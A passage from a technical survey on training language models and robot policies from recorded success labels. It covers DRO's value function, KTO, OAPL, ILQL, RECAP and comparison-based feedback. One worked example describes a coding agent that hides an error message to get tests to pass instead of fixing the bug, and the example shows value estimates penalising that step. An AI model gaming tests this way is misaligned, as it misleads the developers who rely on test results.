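Richemond and colleagues prove that this loss has only one best solution if the behaviour policy and the reference model can produce the same responses. The loss is zero at π* and V*, and it can't be negative, so any other best solution must also have a loss of zero and satisfy the equation for every response. Solving for π gives the reference probabilities multiplied by exp(r/τ) and divided by exp(V/τ). The resulting probabilities must add up to one, so V(x) must equal V*(x).

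The behaviour policy determines only how often each response appears in the average. If the error is zero on every response, those frequencies don't matter, so DRO can be trained on a log from an unknown system. DRO also works when users disagree. A squared error is lowest at the average, so a response that 60% of users like gets a reward of 0.6.

But the theorem assumes unlimited data. If every prompt in the log has only one response, a value network could memorise each label, setting V(x) to 1 after a thumbs-up and 0 after a thumbs-down. The loss would then be zero with the policy unchanged. DRO can learn from such a log only if the value network generalises across similar prompts instead of memorising their labels.

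### Why recorded data need a baseline

For each recorded response, DRO changes the policy's parameters in the direction

[r(x,y) − V(x) − τ·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]·∇log π(y|x)

where ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that makes the response more likely. As in the earlier example of two equally good replies, leaving out V(x) only adds noise when the responses are fresh, but it biases the updates when they are recorded. When the responses come from the current policy, the subtracted part averages to zero:

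Σ π(y|x)·V(x)·∇log π(y|x) = V(x)·∇Σ π(y|x) = V(x)·∇1 = 0

The first step works because π·∇log π equals ∇π, and the last because the probabilities always add up to one.

With recorded responses, the weights are the behaviour policy's probabilities μ(y|x), and the sum becomes

V(x)·Σ μ(y|x)·∇log π(y|x)

This is V(x) times the update from ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the log. Leaving out the value function in effect also trains the model to imitate every recorded response, good or bad, most strongly on the easiest prompts.

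*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* proves a more general result about updates that may reweight the responses, add a KL penalty and subtract a baseline that depends on the prompt. With recorded data, such an update can leave the best policy unchanged in only two ways. It can weight each response by its probability under the best policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy, or it can combine the KL penalty with a baseline equal to V*(x).

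The weights are impractical for long responses because each one is a product of per-token ratios. If the new policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the response's weight is about 17,000. The weights also require the behaviour policy's probabilities, as TOPR's taper does.

DRO's penalty also has a weakness on recorded data, because its average update equals that of the KL penalty only when the responses come from the current policy. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, analysed the corresponding penalty in methods such as DPO. On recorded data, that penalty restrains only the recorded responses and can shift probability to unlabelled responses outside the data. DRO's loss likewise has no term for responses outside the data.

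### One baseline for an easy and a hard prompt

Suppose τ = 1, a good response earns a reward of 1 and a bad one 0, and the reference model generated the logged responses. The model succeeds 90% of the time on an easy prompt and 10% of the time on a hard one. The last row of the table gives the success rate that minimises DRO's loss when a shared baseline of 0.5 replaces V*(x).

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
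|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the reference model | 90% | 10% |
| V*(x) | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Advantage of a success | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Advantage of a failure | −0.93 | −0.16 |
| Success rate of the best policy | 96% | 23% |
| Success rate with a shared baseline of 0.5 | 95% | 36% |

The shared baseline gives every success an advantage of 0.5 and every failure an advantage of −0.5. A routine success on the easy prompt therefore gets over seven times the credit it should, and a routine failure on the hard prompt gets three times the penalty it should.

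On the hard prompt, the loss now targets a 39% drop in the probability of each failure. Successes would have to become 4.5 times as likely to absorb the lost probability, but their own target is only 1.6 times. The loss is lowest between the two, when successes become 3.6 times as likely. This is closer to 4.5 than to 1.6 because failures make up 90% of the data.

The policy's success rate is 36% rather than 23% because it has moved too far from the reference model. After the KL penalty is subtracted, its score is 0.12, compared with 0.16 for the best policy and 0.10 for the reference model, so it loses about three-quarters of the possible gain. The shared baseline has the same effect as changing τ to 0.6 on the hard prompt and 1.3 on the easy one. It would therefore allow the most drift on hard prompts, where developers have the fewest examples of success.

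Richemond and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage from a wrong value function. The error in any response's log-probability is at most

(2/τ)·max|(V^π(x) − V(x))·(1 − π(y|x)/μ(y|x))|

where V^π(x) is the correct value for the trained policy π and the maximum is over all responses. The limit is zero if V is correct, and also if the trained policy still matches the behaviour policy. A weaker penalty (a smaller τ) makes the same mistake in V more costly.

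### DRO-V against KTO

The practical version, DRO-V, trains one network for the policy and another for the value function. At the start, the log-ratios are zero and the value network learns the average reward of the recorded responses for each prompt (0.9 and 0.1 in the example). As the policy improves, the values rise towards 0.93 and 0.16.

Richemond and colleagues tested DRO-V on UltraFeedback with two T5 language models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters. With PaLM 2, an older Google model, as the judge, DRO-V's answers beat KTO's 63.4% of the time for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger one. Against the original fine-tuned model, DRO-V won 78.9% of comparisons with the smaller model and 81.5% with the larger, while KTO won 67.5% and 78.2%. DRO-V's lead in these comparisons was therefore 11 points with the smaller model and 3 with the larger.

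In this comparison, DRO-V learned from UltraFeedback's numerical scores, whereas KTO got a single bit per response, which recorded whether the score was above the average of the current batch. The comparison therefore did not test DRO-V on binary labels. KTO's labels also depended on the batch, so the same response could be labelled good in one batch and bad in another. A prompt could also appear with several responses, which makes its value easier to learn than in an ordinary log.

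The researchers tried three values of τ for KTO, and the highest, 5.0, worked best, so an even higher value might have done better. For DRO-V they used the default of 1.0, which was also the best of the three values they later tested.

They then tested the design of the value function on the smaller model, with shorter training. The table shows win rates against the original fine-tuned model.

| | One value for the whole batch | Separate values for each token |
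|---|---|---|
| Separate networks for policy and value | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| One shared network | 57.6% | 55.5% |

Using separate networks mattered most, and finer values added 4.5 points only when the networks were separate. Even with one value per batch, DRO-V exceeded KTO's 67.5% win rate, so much of its advantage at this size must have come from something other than prompt-specific values, such as the full scores or the squared loss. Changing the value network's learning rate made little difference.

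DRO-P, a simpler version without a value network, beat the original model but performed worse than DRO-V. DRO-P needs the variance of the error across several responses to the same prompt. When each prompt has only one response, it uses the variance across the batch instead, so the prompts in a batch again share a baseline.

### What can be said for KTO

Richemond and colleagues argue that KTO leads to suboptimal policies because it assumes that Z(x) is the same for every prompt in a batch. They also object to building a theory of human risk aversion into the loss.

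The first criticism is right if the aim is to reach π*, but KTO's reference point, z₀, has another purpose. *Humanline* (2025), which tests versions of DPO and KTO, notes that z₀ "exists purely to control the loss saturation", meaning the flattening of the loss curve. A mistake in z₀ changes how much an example counts, but training still pushes approved responses up and rejected ones down. In DRO, a mistake in V(x) can reverse the push. If the value network estimates 1.1 for an easy prompt, even a successful response falls below the estimate and is pushed down.

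The flattening also gives KTO some protection against mislabelled responses, whereas DRO's squared error keeps growing with distance. KTO also doesn't require training a second network. These are good reasons to try KTO on noisy labels, but it doesn't account for prompt difficulty, because it gives routine and surprising successes the same credit.

### Doing without the value network

Later work mostly keeps DRO's equation but looks for an easier way to get V*(x). *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) removes the learned value function to make training simpler and more robust. *DGRO* (2025) treats DRO and the method used to train the language model Kimi k1.5 as special cases of one framework. The Kimi k1.5 method replaces V(x) with the average reward of several sampled responses to the prompt.

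*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) changes the reward so that Z(x) is known exactly. Each response's reward becomes its rank among the reference model's responses to the same prompt, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. These ranks are spread evenly on every prompt, however hard it is, so

Z = τ·(exp(1/τ) − 1)

With τ = 1, V* is 0.54 for every prompt, so a shared baseline is correct. But ranking doesn't work with thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels because they produce too many ties. If 90% of responses succeed, all of the successful ones share one rank. The paper leaves DRO out of its experiments, partly because no open implementation existed. That may also explain why DRO-V has had so few independent tests.

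### Estimating the value from several responses

V*(x) is an average over the reference model's responses, so developers can estimate it by sampling:

V̂(x) = τ·log[(1/G)·Σ exp(r(x,y_i)/τ)]

where G is the number of responses. As τ grows, the estimate approaches their average reward, and as τ shrinks, it approaches the best reward among them.

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, used this estimate in their method, A*-PO. They sampled eight answers to each mathematics problem from the reference model, scored them as right or wrong, and calculated V̂(x) once. They then minimised DRO's squared error on fresh answers, one per problem at a time. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved 76.2% of a standard set of problems, compared with 74.4% for PPO and 73.2% for GRPO, in about half the training time. Smaller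 models did about as well with A*-PO as with the other methods. Using more than eight samples improved results little. However, when the reference model has a 10% chance of solving a problem, all eight answers are wrong 43% of the time, and the estimated value is then zero.

These results show that the regression is efficient, but they provide little evidence about whether recorded data require a baseline, because A*-PO trains on fresh answers, for which the choice of baseline barely changes the average update.

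Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy (OAPL) is a better test because it trains on old answers. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) use the model that wrote the answers as the reference model and estimate V̂(x) from a group of its answers to each prompt. They chose this over DRO's value network because training a second network can take a lot of compute.

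In one experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight programs for each coding problem, and the researchers dropped the problems it never solved. They trained the model on this fixed set for about 400 updates, then collected a second set and trained on that. The trained model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which was trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO, and used about 200,000 programs compared with DeepCoder's 650,000. Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four checkpoints, which may slightly overstate their method's performance. In mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with OAPL also beat GRPO on three competition benchmarks, although OAPL updated the model that wrote the answers only every 50 updates. *KARL* (2026) uses OAPL to train search agents on several kinds of task at once and reports that it needed none of the usual stabilising tricks.

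DRO's squared error therefore works on old data with models several times larger than T5. But OAPL differs from GRPO in much more than its baseline, so these comparisons don't isolate the contribution of V*(x). OAPL also needs several automatically checked answers per prompt from a known model. A log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has none of these, so a value network like DRO-V's would have to make up for the missing answers.

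### Baselines that are too high or too low

A*-PO and OAPL also depart from the formula in practice, using one constant to estimate V̂(x) and another in the regression. A*-PO uses 0.5 for the estimate and 0.001 for the regression. On a prompt with a 10% success rate, the exact value for 0.001 is 0.998, so a success would have an advantage of 0.002 and nearly all the training signal would come from failures. The estimate with 0.5 is about 0.25, which gives successes an advantage of 0.75.

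*Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues, 2026) explains why this departure helps on old data. A baseline below the correct value makes the learned policy more cautious than the exact solution, and one above it makes the policy more aggressive and less stable. The two prompts that shared a baseline of 0.5 fit this pattern. The baseline was too low for the easy prompt, so the policy moved too little, and too high for the hard prompt, so it moved too far.

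They also show that using a single constant in OAPL tends to produce an overly aggressive policy, even though the estimate is meant to be exact. Each answer is included in the baseline it is compared with, so a success raises its own baseline. They instead subtract a baseline equal to the group's average reward minus τ. If a quarter of the answers are right and τ = 0.1, this baseline is 0.15.

Sakhi and colleagues compared the two baselines on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with four answers per problem. OAPL became unstable when the penalty was weak or the answers were up to 256 updates old, while training with the lower baseline stayed stable and led to higher accuracy. However, they ran OAPL with one constant instead of the separate constants that Ritter and colleagues used to stabilise it.

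*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* gives a theoretical reason to prefer a baseline that is too low over one that is too high. With the exact baseline, its performance guarantee requires data that cover the responses of every candidate policy, whereas with a lower baseline, the trained policy is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well. A learned value network will be too high on some prompts and too low on others, so subtracting a small margin from its predictions might make DRO-V safer when the log covers responses unevenly, though the policy would also copy more of the log's mediocre responses.

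## Finding the good steps in long tasks with value functions

DRO learns one value per prompt, which suits a label that covers a single response. In a long task, one label covers a whole sequence of actions. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds foundation models for robots, sends its robots motor commands 50 times a second. A 200-second attempt to make an espresso therefore involves 10,000 commands but gets only one label, for success or failure. A robot that grinds and tamps the coffee correctly and then spills the cup gets the same label as one that never picks up the coffee holder. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps contributed to the success or failure.

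### From one label to a judgement of each step

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs programs by itself, tries 100 times to fix a bug, and 18 attempts pass the tests. In 40 attempts, the agent first reproduces the bug, and 12 of these pass. In 30 of those 40, it then just hides the error message, and 3 pass. In the other 10, it fixes the cause, and 9 pass.

A value function fitted to these labels predicts the chance of success from each point. The table follows one attempt that failed.

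| What the agent did | Value before | Value after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the bug | 0.18 | 0.30 | +0.12 |
| Hid the error message | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Ran the tests, which failed | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |

The changes add up to −0.18, which is the final result (0) minus the starting value (0.18). Reproducing the bug was a good step even though the attempt failed. Filtered imitation would discard this step with the rest of the attempt, and lowering the probability of every step in the attempt would teach the agent not to reproduce bugs.

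If the steps also have rewards of their own, the advantage of what the agent does over the next N steps is

A = r₁ + … + r_N + V(situation after N steps) − V(current situation)

### Combining parts of failed attempts

A value function can also find a plan that no single recorded attempt contains. Suppose an agent makes two attempts to fix a bug, each with a ten-minute limit. In the first, it runs the failing test and finds the faulty line in two minutes, then spends three minutes on a wrong fix. In the second, it reads the files one by one and takes 12 minutes to find the same line, then corrects it in three. Both attempts fail, but combining the start of the first with the end of the second would fix the bug in five minutes.

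Whether a learner discovers this depends on how it estimates values. Suppose each minute gives a reward of −1 and a wrong program gives −100. A Monte Carlo estimate averages the total rewards that followed each choice. This gives −105 for running the test and −15 for reading the files, so the slower start gets the higher value. Q-learning instead computes values as if the agent will make the best known choice at each later point. The best known continuation after finding the faulty line has a value of −3, so running the test is worth −2 − 3 = −5 and reading the files is worth −12 − 3 = −15.

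The method needs evidence that some continuation from the shared point works. Here the evidence is a correct fix that came too late. If the log contained only two failure marks, all the values would be equal and the method would have nothing to combine. With binary labels, at least one other attempt through the same point must have succeeded.

### Implicit Q-learning for language

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, applied this idea to recorded text. Their method, ILQL, treats each token as an action. It learns Q(h,a), the total reward to expect after adding token a to the text h, and V(h), the value of the text so far. Q is trained towards the immediate reward plus the value of the longer text. V is trained towards Q with a lopsided squared error:

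|τ − 1(Q < V)|·(Q − V)²

The indicator 1(Q < V) equals 1 when Q is below V and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, a Q above V gets nine times the weight of one equally far below it. If one in ten recorded next tokens leads to certain success and the others to failure, an ordinary average gives V = 0.1, whereas this loss gives V = 0.5. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded token. Training never requires value estimates for tokens outside the log, which could be far too high.

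To write new text, ILQL takes a model fine-tuned on the whole log, μ, and changes its probabilities to

μ(a|h)·exp[(Q(h,a) − V(h))/β]

before rescaling them to add up to one. This has the same form as the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, applied one token at a time.

Snell and colleagues illustrate the benefit of planning over several steps with film reviews. Suppose good reviews in a dataset usually begin "The movie was" and bad ones "The movie wasn't", but the very best also begin "The movie wasn't". A single-step method, which picks the recorded choice with the best average outcome, avoids "The movie wasn't". ILQL can choose that opening and continue as the best reviews do.

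They tested the method on a game in which a model asks questions about a hidden image. The model loses a point for each turn until a program can identify the image from the dialogue. Two other versions also penalised questions that got a yes, a no or any other uninformative answer, which made the recorded dialogues much worse examples to follow.

| Method | Original reward | Yes/no penalty | Broader penalty |
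|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all dialogues | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Filtered imitation | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Single-step values | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

Value functions helped a lot on the poor data, where single-step values provided most of the improvement over filtered imitation. They did not help when the data were already nearly optimal.

Another test used feedback closer to thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The models, all versions of GPT-2 small, learned from four million Reddit comments to write replies that would receive a positive vote count, with a reward of 10 for a positive count and 0 for a negative one. ILQL averaged 9.83, filtered imitation 7.06 and single-step values 6.23. A classifier trained on other comments assigned these scores, so they measure predicted votes. Snell and colleagues warn that ILQL may not work on highly suboptimal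 data.

### RECAP: from outcome labels to a tag on every action

The largest test of value functions on long tasks with success labels used robots. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe a vision-language-action (VLA) model from Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained it with RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies).

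The robot first attempts the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator watches and takes over to correct a mistake. The researchers add all of this data, including the failed attempts, to the earlier demonstrations.

Next, they train a value function to predict how much time remains until success. The reward is −1 for each step, 0 for a successful ending and a large negative number for a failed one. They divide the total reward by the length of the task's longest attempt, which puts the values between −1 and 0. If that attempt lasted 200 seconds, a value of −0.40 corresponds to 80 seconds of remaining work.

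The value function spreads its prediction over 201 bins between −1 and 0, and its value is the average. This lets it represent an attempt that will probably succeed soon but might fail. If a failure counts as −1, a 90% chance of finishing in 60 seconds and a 10% chance of failure give

0.9 × (−0.30) + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.37

so the risk costs as much as 14 extra seconds.

The value function is a Monte Carlo estimate, trained on what followed each recorded situation. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a Q-function would be closer to optimal, but found their version simple and highly reliable. Unlike Q-learning, this estimate cannot combine parts of different attempts. RECAP partly makes up for this by repeating the cycle, with the improved robot collecting new attempts whose outcomes help train the next value function.

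The researchers then compute an advantage for each action from the change in value over the next 50 steps, or one second. Suppose the value rises from −0.40 to −0.385. The second itself cost 0.005, so the advantage is

−0.005 − 0.385 + 0.40 = 0.010

The robot did three seconds' worth of work in one second, so it gained two seconds. If it instead drops an object and the value falls to −0.60, the advantage is −0.205.

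Each advantage becomes a binary tag in the model's input, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether it exceeds a threshold. The threshold is usually set so that about 40% of the robot's own actions count as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was reliable but slow, Amin and colleagues raised the threshold so that only 10% did. Every correction by an operator counts as positive, whatever the value function predicts.

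Finally, the model learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, given their tags. The researchers leave out the tag 30% of the time, so the model also learns how the robot behaves on average. After deployment it always receives the positive tag. The tag can be given extra influence by sampling from

π(action)·[π(action | positive)/π(action)]^w

where w is the strength of the guidance. At w = 1 the formula reduces to the policy under the positive tag. Suppose 40% of actions in some situation are positive, but 80% of the instances of one particular movement are. That movement becomes twice as likely at w = 1. At w = 2 its weight is multiplied by four before rescaling. Amin and colleagues mostly relied on the threshold, because strong guidance can produce overly aggressive movements.

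Tagging whole attempts as good or bad works in the same way but, unlike the advantage tag, cannot separate the good steps of a failed attempt from the bad ones. The advantage tag is still only one bit, so a movement that saves half a second gets the same tag as one that saves five seconds.

### Why RECAP avoids policy gradients and weighted imitation

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO raise or lower the log-probability of each action according to its advantage. The robot model produces continuous actions by flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into an action, so the probability of that action is hard to compute. PPO also works best with fresh data every few updates, which is hard to collect on real robots. Ordinary language models don't have the probability problem, so it doesn't rule out policy gradients for chatbots.

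Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is a form of imitation that multiplies each action's loss by a factor such as exp(A/β). It works with flow matching, but Amin and colleagues object that it discards or nearly ignores much of the data, which makes it filtered imitation. RECAP trains on bad actions at full weight, using them as examples of what the negative tag means.

They compared the three approaches on folding T-shirts and shorts, using the data collected for the final RECAP model. PPO was stable only with very small updates, and it performed poorly with them. AWR succeeded fairly often but folded slowly. RECAP completed far more garments per hour than either. The comparison is imperfect because PPO and AWR started from a model pretrained without advantage tags, while RECAP started from one that had already learned to use them.

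### Results on laundry, coffee and boxes

Amin and colleagues measured success rates and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. Their main baseline was the same robot model, pretrained with advantage tags and fine-tuned on demonstrations of the task. Adding the robot's own attempts and the corrections to the training data more than doubled throughput on espresso and on varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final model succeeded in over 90% of attempts on every task except varied laundry, which they scored on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items.

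For T-shirts and shorts, the researchers collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without corrections. Throughput rose by 50% overall. The success rate passed 90% in the first round, and the second round mainly made the robot faster. For box assembly, they collected 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections per round. Throughput fell after the first round but was double its starting level after the second. In longer demonstrations, the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours.

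Another experiment targeted one mistake, folding a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues credit this to reinforcement learning without any corrections, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much the corrections contributed.

These are strong results for tasks lasting several minutes. They show that the whole procedure works, but not how much the value function contributed, because the final model also had more data and, on most tasks, corrections. A comparison with filtered imitation on the same attempts is missing.

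### Later tests of the value function

*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) made that comparison on a chess-playing robot. Imitating every attempt gave a success rate of 30%, imitating only the successes gave 33%, and three versions of RECAP gave 30–31%. One of the three had no value function. It labeled every moment of a successful attempt positive and every moment of a failed one negative, and it did as well as the others. With longer training, imitating only the successes gave 34% and the RECAP versions gave 29–32%. The differences are small, but the value function brought no visible benefit.

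Overfitting is one possible reason. A larger value function in the chess study memorised its training episodes and did no better than chance on new ones. Memorisation prevents the method from assigning credit to individual steps. If a value function has learned that a certain attempt will succeed in exactly 80 seconds, it predicts 79 seconds one second later, so the advantage is zero throughout the attempt, even when the movement is clumsy.

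One remedy is cross-fitting, in which developers train a value function on some of the attempts and use it to label the others. *SimPT* (2026) combined this with smoothing the values over time. When a real robot had to insert a network cable, the combination succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, compared with 18 of 25 for standard RECAP, and it solved every case that standard RECAP had solved. Cross-fitting did not help in the chess study, so memorised labels cannot be the whole explanation there.

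A team at the delivery company Meituan also tried RECAP on cable insertion. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) reports that the team got better results when they left failed attempts out of the policy's training, although they still used those attempts to train the value function. This goes against RECAP's main argument for tagging, which is that a policy can learn from bad actions as long as they are tagged as bad.

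Most of these tests cover only part of RECAP. *RePO-VLA* (2026) notes that the official code was unavailable at submission and that a comparison on fixed data leaves out the repeated collection of new attempts. A weak result for the tag on a fixed dataset therefore does not contradict the gains over several rounds of collection.

Other teams have adopted the method with changes. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies it to humanoid robots in shops, using a value function to label training data but not to run the robot. *ROVE* (2026), also on humanoids, takes its tags from a learned critic. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) replaces the value function with a world model that predicts both the value and future situations. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a clothes-folding contest, combined the tags with AWR, so that the policy drew almost entirely on good actions. Its author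 found that the combination helped the robot complete the task more cleanly on the first try, but was less suited to teaching it to recover from a ruined state.

### Letting people mark the bad steps

An operator who takes over from a robot also shows roughly where the attempt went wrong, which may make a value function unnecessary. In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) label the ten steps before each intervention as undesirable and the other steps as desirable, then train a robot model with a loss adapted from KTO. They prefer this to reinforcement learning because general value functions are hard to learn and make the training of large robot models unstable. But this rule can mislabel steps when the mistake happened earlier. If the robot gripped a cable badly a minute before the intervention, the last ten steps may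 be a sensible attempt to recover, but they are still labeled undesirable.

The Meituan team let the operator choose the point instead. In their Rollback procedure, the operator stops a failing robot, returns it to an earlier situation and shows a better continuation. The replaced movements are labeled bad and the new ones good. A policy trained on these labels succeeded in 70% of 30 cable insertions, compared with 60% for RECAP on the same recordings, and got further through the task on average. The difference in success is only three attempts, but it suggests that a few well-placed human labels can work about as well as a learned value function. These labels take more effort than marking success, since somebody has to supervise the robot and be able to undo what it did.

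Corrections aren't always good in every respect either. In Zhao, Yan and colleagues' *BEE* (2026), a model learns how people would correct each proposed movement and how consistent those corrections are in each direction. The policy must stay close to the correction in directions where people agree but can depart from it where they vary. RECAP, by contrast, marks the whole correction as positive. Amin and colleagues themselves note that experts cannot guarantee consistent corrections or improve subtle qualities such as speed.

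### Whether the value estimate or the policy is at fault

Researchers have usually blamed the value function when offline learning performs poorly. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* with 15,488 training runs on eight simulated tasks. They trained the value function and then the policy, varying the method and the amount of data separately for each stage.

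They compared three methods of policy extraction, which means turning values into a policy. AWR imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high advantage. DDPG+BC (deep deterministic policy gradient with behaviour cloning) shifts the policy's actions in the direction that raises Q, while an imitation term keeps them close to the data. The sampling method draws several actions from an imitation policy and takes the one with the highest Q. The table shows scores for four tasks, all with values learned by implicit Q-learning, the method behind ILQL.

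| Task | AWR | DDPG+BC | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Kitchen tasks | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Large maze, success signal only at the goal | 12 | 17 | 24 |

DDPG+BC roughly matched or outperformed AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value function. How the policy was extracted often mattered more than how the values were learned.

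Park and colleagues give three reasons for AWR's weakness. First, AWR can only average recorded actions, so it cannot move beyond them even when the value function assigns higher values to actions outside that range. Second, a few heavily weighted actions may dominate and cause overfitting, since an action with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e². Third, all the weights are positive, so a flexible network can raise the likelihood of every recorded action and end up imitating the whole log.

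Extraction is generally the bottleneck, but the maze is an exception that matters for success labels. Its reward is sparse, its routes are long and its data are poor, and the choice of value function mattered more. With values that only averaged the recorded behaviour, all three extraction methods scored 0. Long tasks with a single success label at the end resemble the maze more than the other tasks, so the general finding may not apply to them.

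Park and colleagues' advice to use DDPG+BC is also hard to apply to RECAP. RECAP's value function rates situations and does not take an action as input, so it cannot indicate how to change a movement. Advantage tags avoid AWR's extreme weights, but at ordinary guidance strength they also keep the policy close to recorded behaviour. Because the robot model is large, Zhao and colleagues froze it and trained a small second policy to adjust its movements towards a higher Q. Their method averaged 91% success on four tasks, compared with 39% for the frozen model alone. However, it learned during new attempts with human help, so the result does not show how well it would work with a fixed log.

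A third source of failure, besides the value function and the extraction step, is that policies drift into unfamiliar situations. Park and colleagues measured how far each policy's actions were from an expert's, both in recorded situations and in those the policy reached by itself. When they let the policies continue training on new attempts, the actions often moved closer to the expert's only in the situations the policies reached themselves. The policies had already learned about as much as they could about the recorded situations.

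This is why varied data can help more than good data. Recordings of an expert with random noise added to its actions generally led to better policies than cleaner recordings, because they covered more situations. A company with a log of a coding agent's work therefore has reason to keep the clumsy attempts, which may contain the only examples of how to continue after a mistake. RECAP's repeated rounds address the same problem, since each round records the situations that the robot encounters under its current policy.

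### Giving unlabelled poor data the lowest reward

Much poor data has no labels. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, propose a simple way to use it called Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP). They give every step of the poor data the lowest possible reward and train a reward model on these labels before asking people for feedback. The agent then trains briefly on the same data and tries some new behaviour, so that people don't spend time judging more behaviour already known to be bad.

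Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four methods that learn from comparisons and tested them on nine simulated robot tasks. The poor data were 50,000 steps of random movement, and a program supplied the comparisons. SDP significantly improved the final result or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and did no significant harm in the others. It worked less well with only 5,000 poor steps. SDP also helped on two simple balancing tasks in a study with 16 people, who gave 40 or 48 comparisons per agent.

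Some of the labels may be wrong. Muslimani and Taylor define suboptimal data as behaviour in which every step earns close to the minimum reward, and found that the resulting bias was low. Random behaviour fits this definition, but a competent system's failed attempt does not, because most of its steps may be good. If SDP were applied to the coding agent's failures, the reward model would learn that reproducing a bug is as bad as hiding the error message.

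SDP also worked with somewhat better data. When Muslimani and Taylor used recordings of related tasks by partly trained agents, which scored 15–20% as high as a fully trained agent, the results were similar to those with poor data from the target task. A deployed assistant performs far better than those agents, so giving every unrated reply in a chatbot's log the lowest reward would repeat the mistake of treating silence as disapproval. SDP is safer when the source of the data guarantees that nearly every step is bad, as with the output of an untrained model.

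## Whether comparisons, finer ratings or fresh data do better

Value functions get more out of the success labels a team already has. A team can also collect different data by asking people to compare responses, letting them rate on a scale with more than two points, or having the current model write new responses for people to judge.

### Ratings and rankings of the same responses

Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes the effect of the prompt's difficulty, which is the same for both. If a single underlying quality determined people's judgements, comparing two responses would give the same order as rating each one separately. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this on responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Annotators scored individual responses from 1 to 7. Separately, annotators compared pairs of the same responses and chose the better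 one or called them equal.

| Result of the two formats | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same response preferred | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Equal in both | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Equal in one, a preference in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues summarise this as disagreement in about 60% of pairs, but ties account for most of it. When both formats produced a preference, the two matched about two-thirds of the time. Some of the remaining disagreement is ordinary noise. Even when everyone compared pairs, a fourth annotator agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting a tie on just one side as half an agreement.

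The format also affected what people paid attention to. In one example, people who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated them separately marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

Ratings produced more ties than comparisons (41% versus 31% among human annotators), and binary labels would produce even more. About 80% of the ratings were above 4. If each of these counted as a thumbs-up and the labels of the two responses were independent, 68% of pairs would tie. Comparisons can therefore distinguish between many responses that would get the same binary label.

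To find out which format trains better models, the researchers fitted one reward model to GPT-3.5's ratings and another to its comparisons. Each then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses. When people compared the results with answers from an older OpenAI model, random Alpaca responses won 33.9% of the time, the rating-trained picks 39.2% and the comparison-trained picks 45.1%. When people rated every answer separately, the two kinds of picks improved on Alpaca by about the same amount (5 and 4.3 points). Training on comparisons did better only when people also judged the final answers by comparison. Chatbot users usually see one reply at a time, so a company has less reason to expect the larger gain from comparisons.

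### Comparing answers to different requests

A log usually holds only one response per prompt, so there is no second response to compare it with. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to compare responses to different prompts and decide which one better answered its own prompt. In one pair, the first reply suggested dry skin as the reason a dog was scratching, and the second refused to give a chilli recipe because the chatbot had no experience of cooking. Each had already lost to a better reply to the same prompt. Annotators preferred the reply about the dog to the refusal because it at least answered the question.

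Annotators compared pairs of responses to different prompts, where both had won, or both had lost, against another response to their own prompt. They expressed a preference in 71% of these cases, so comparisons across prompts can rank failures that have the same original label.

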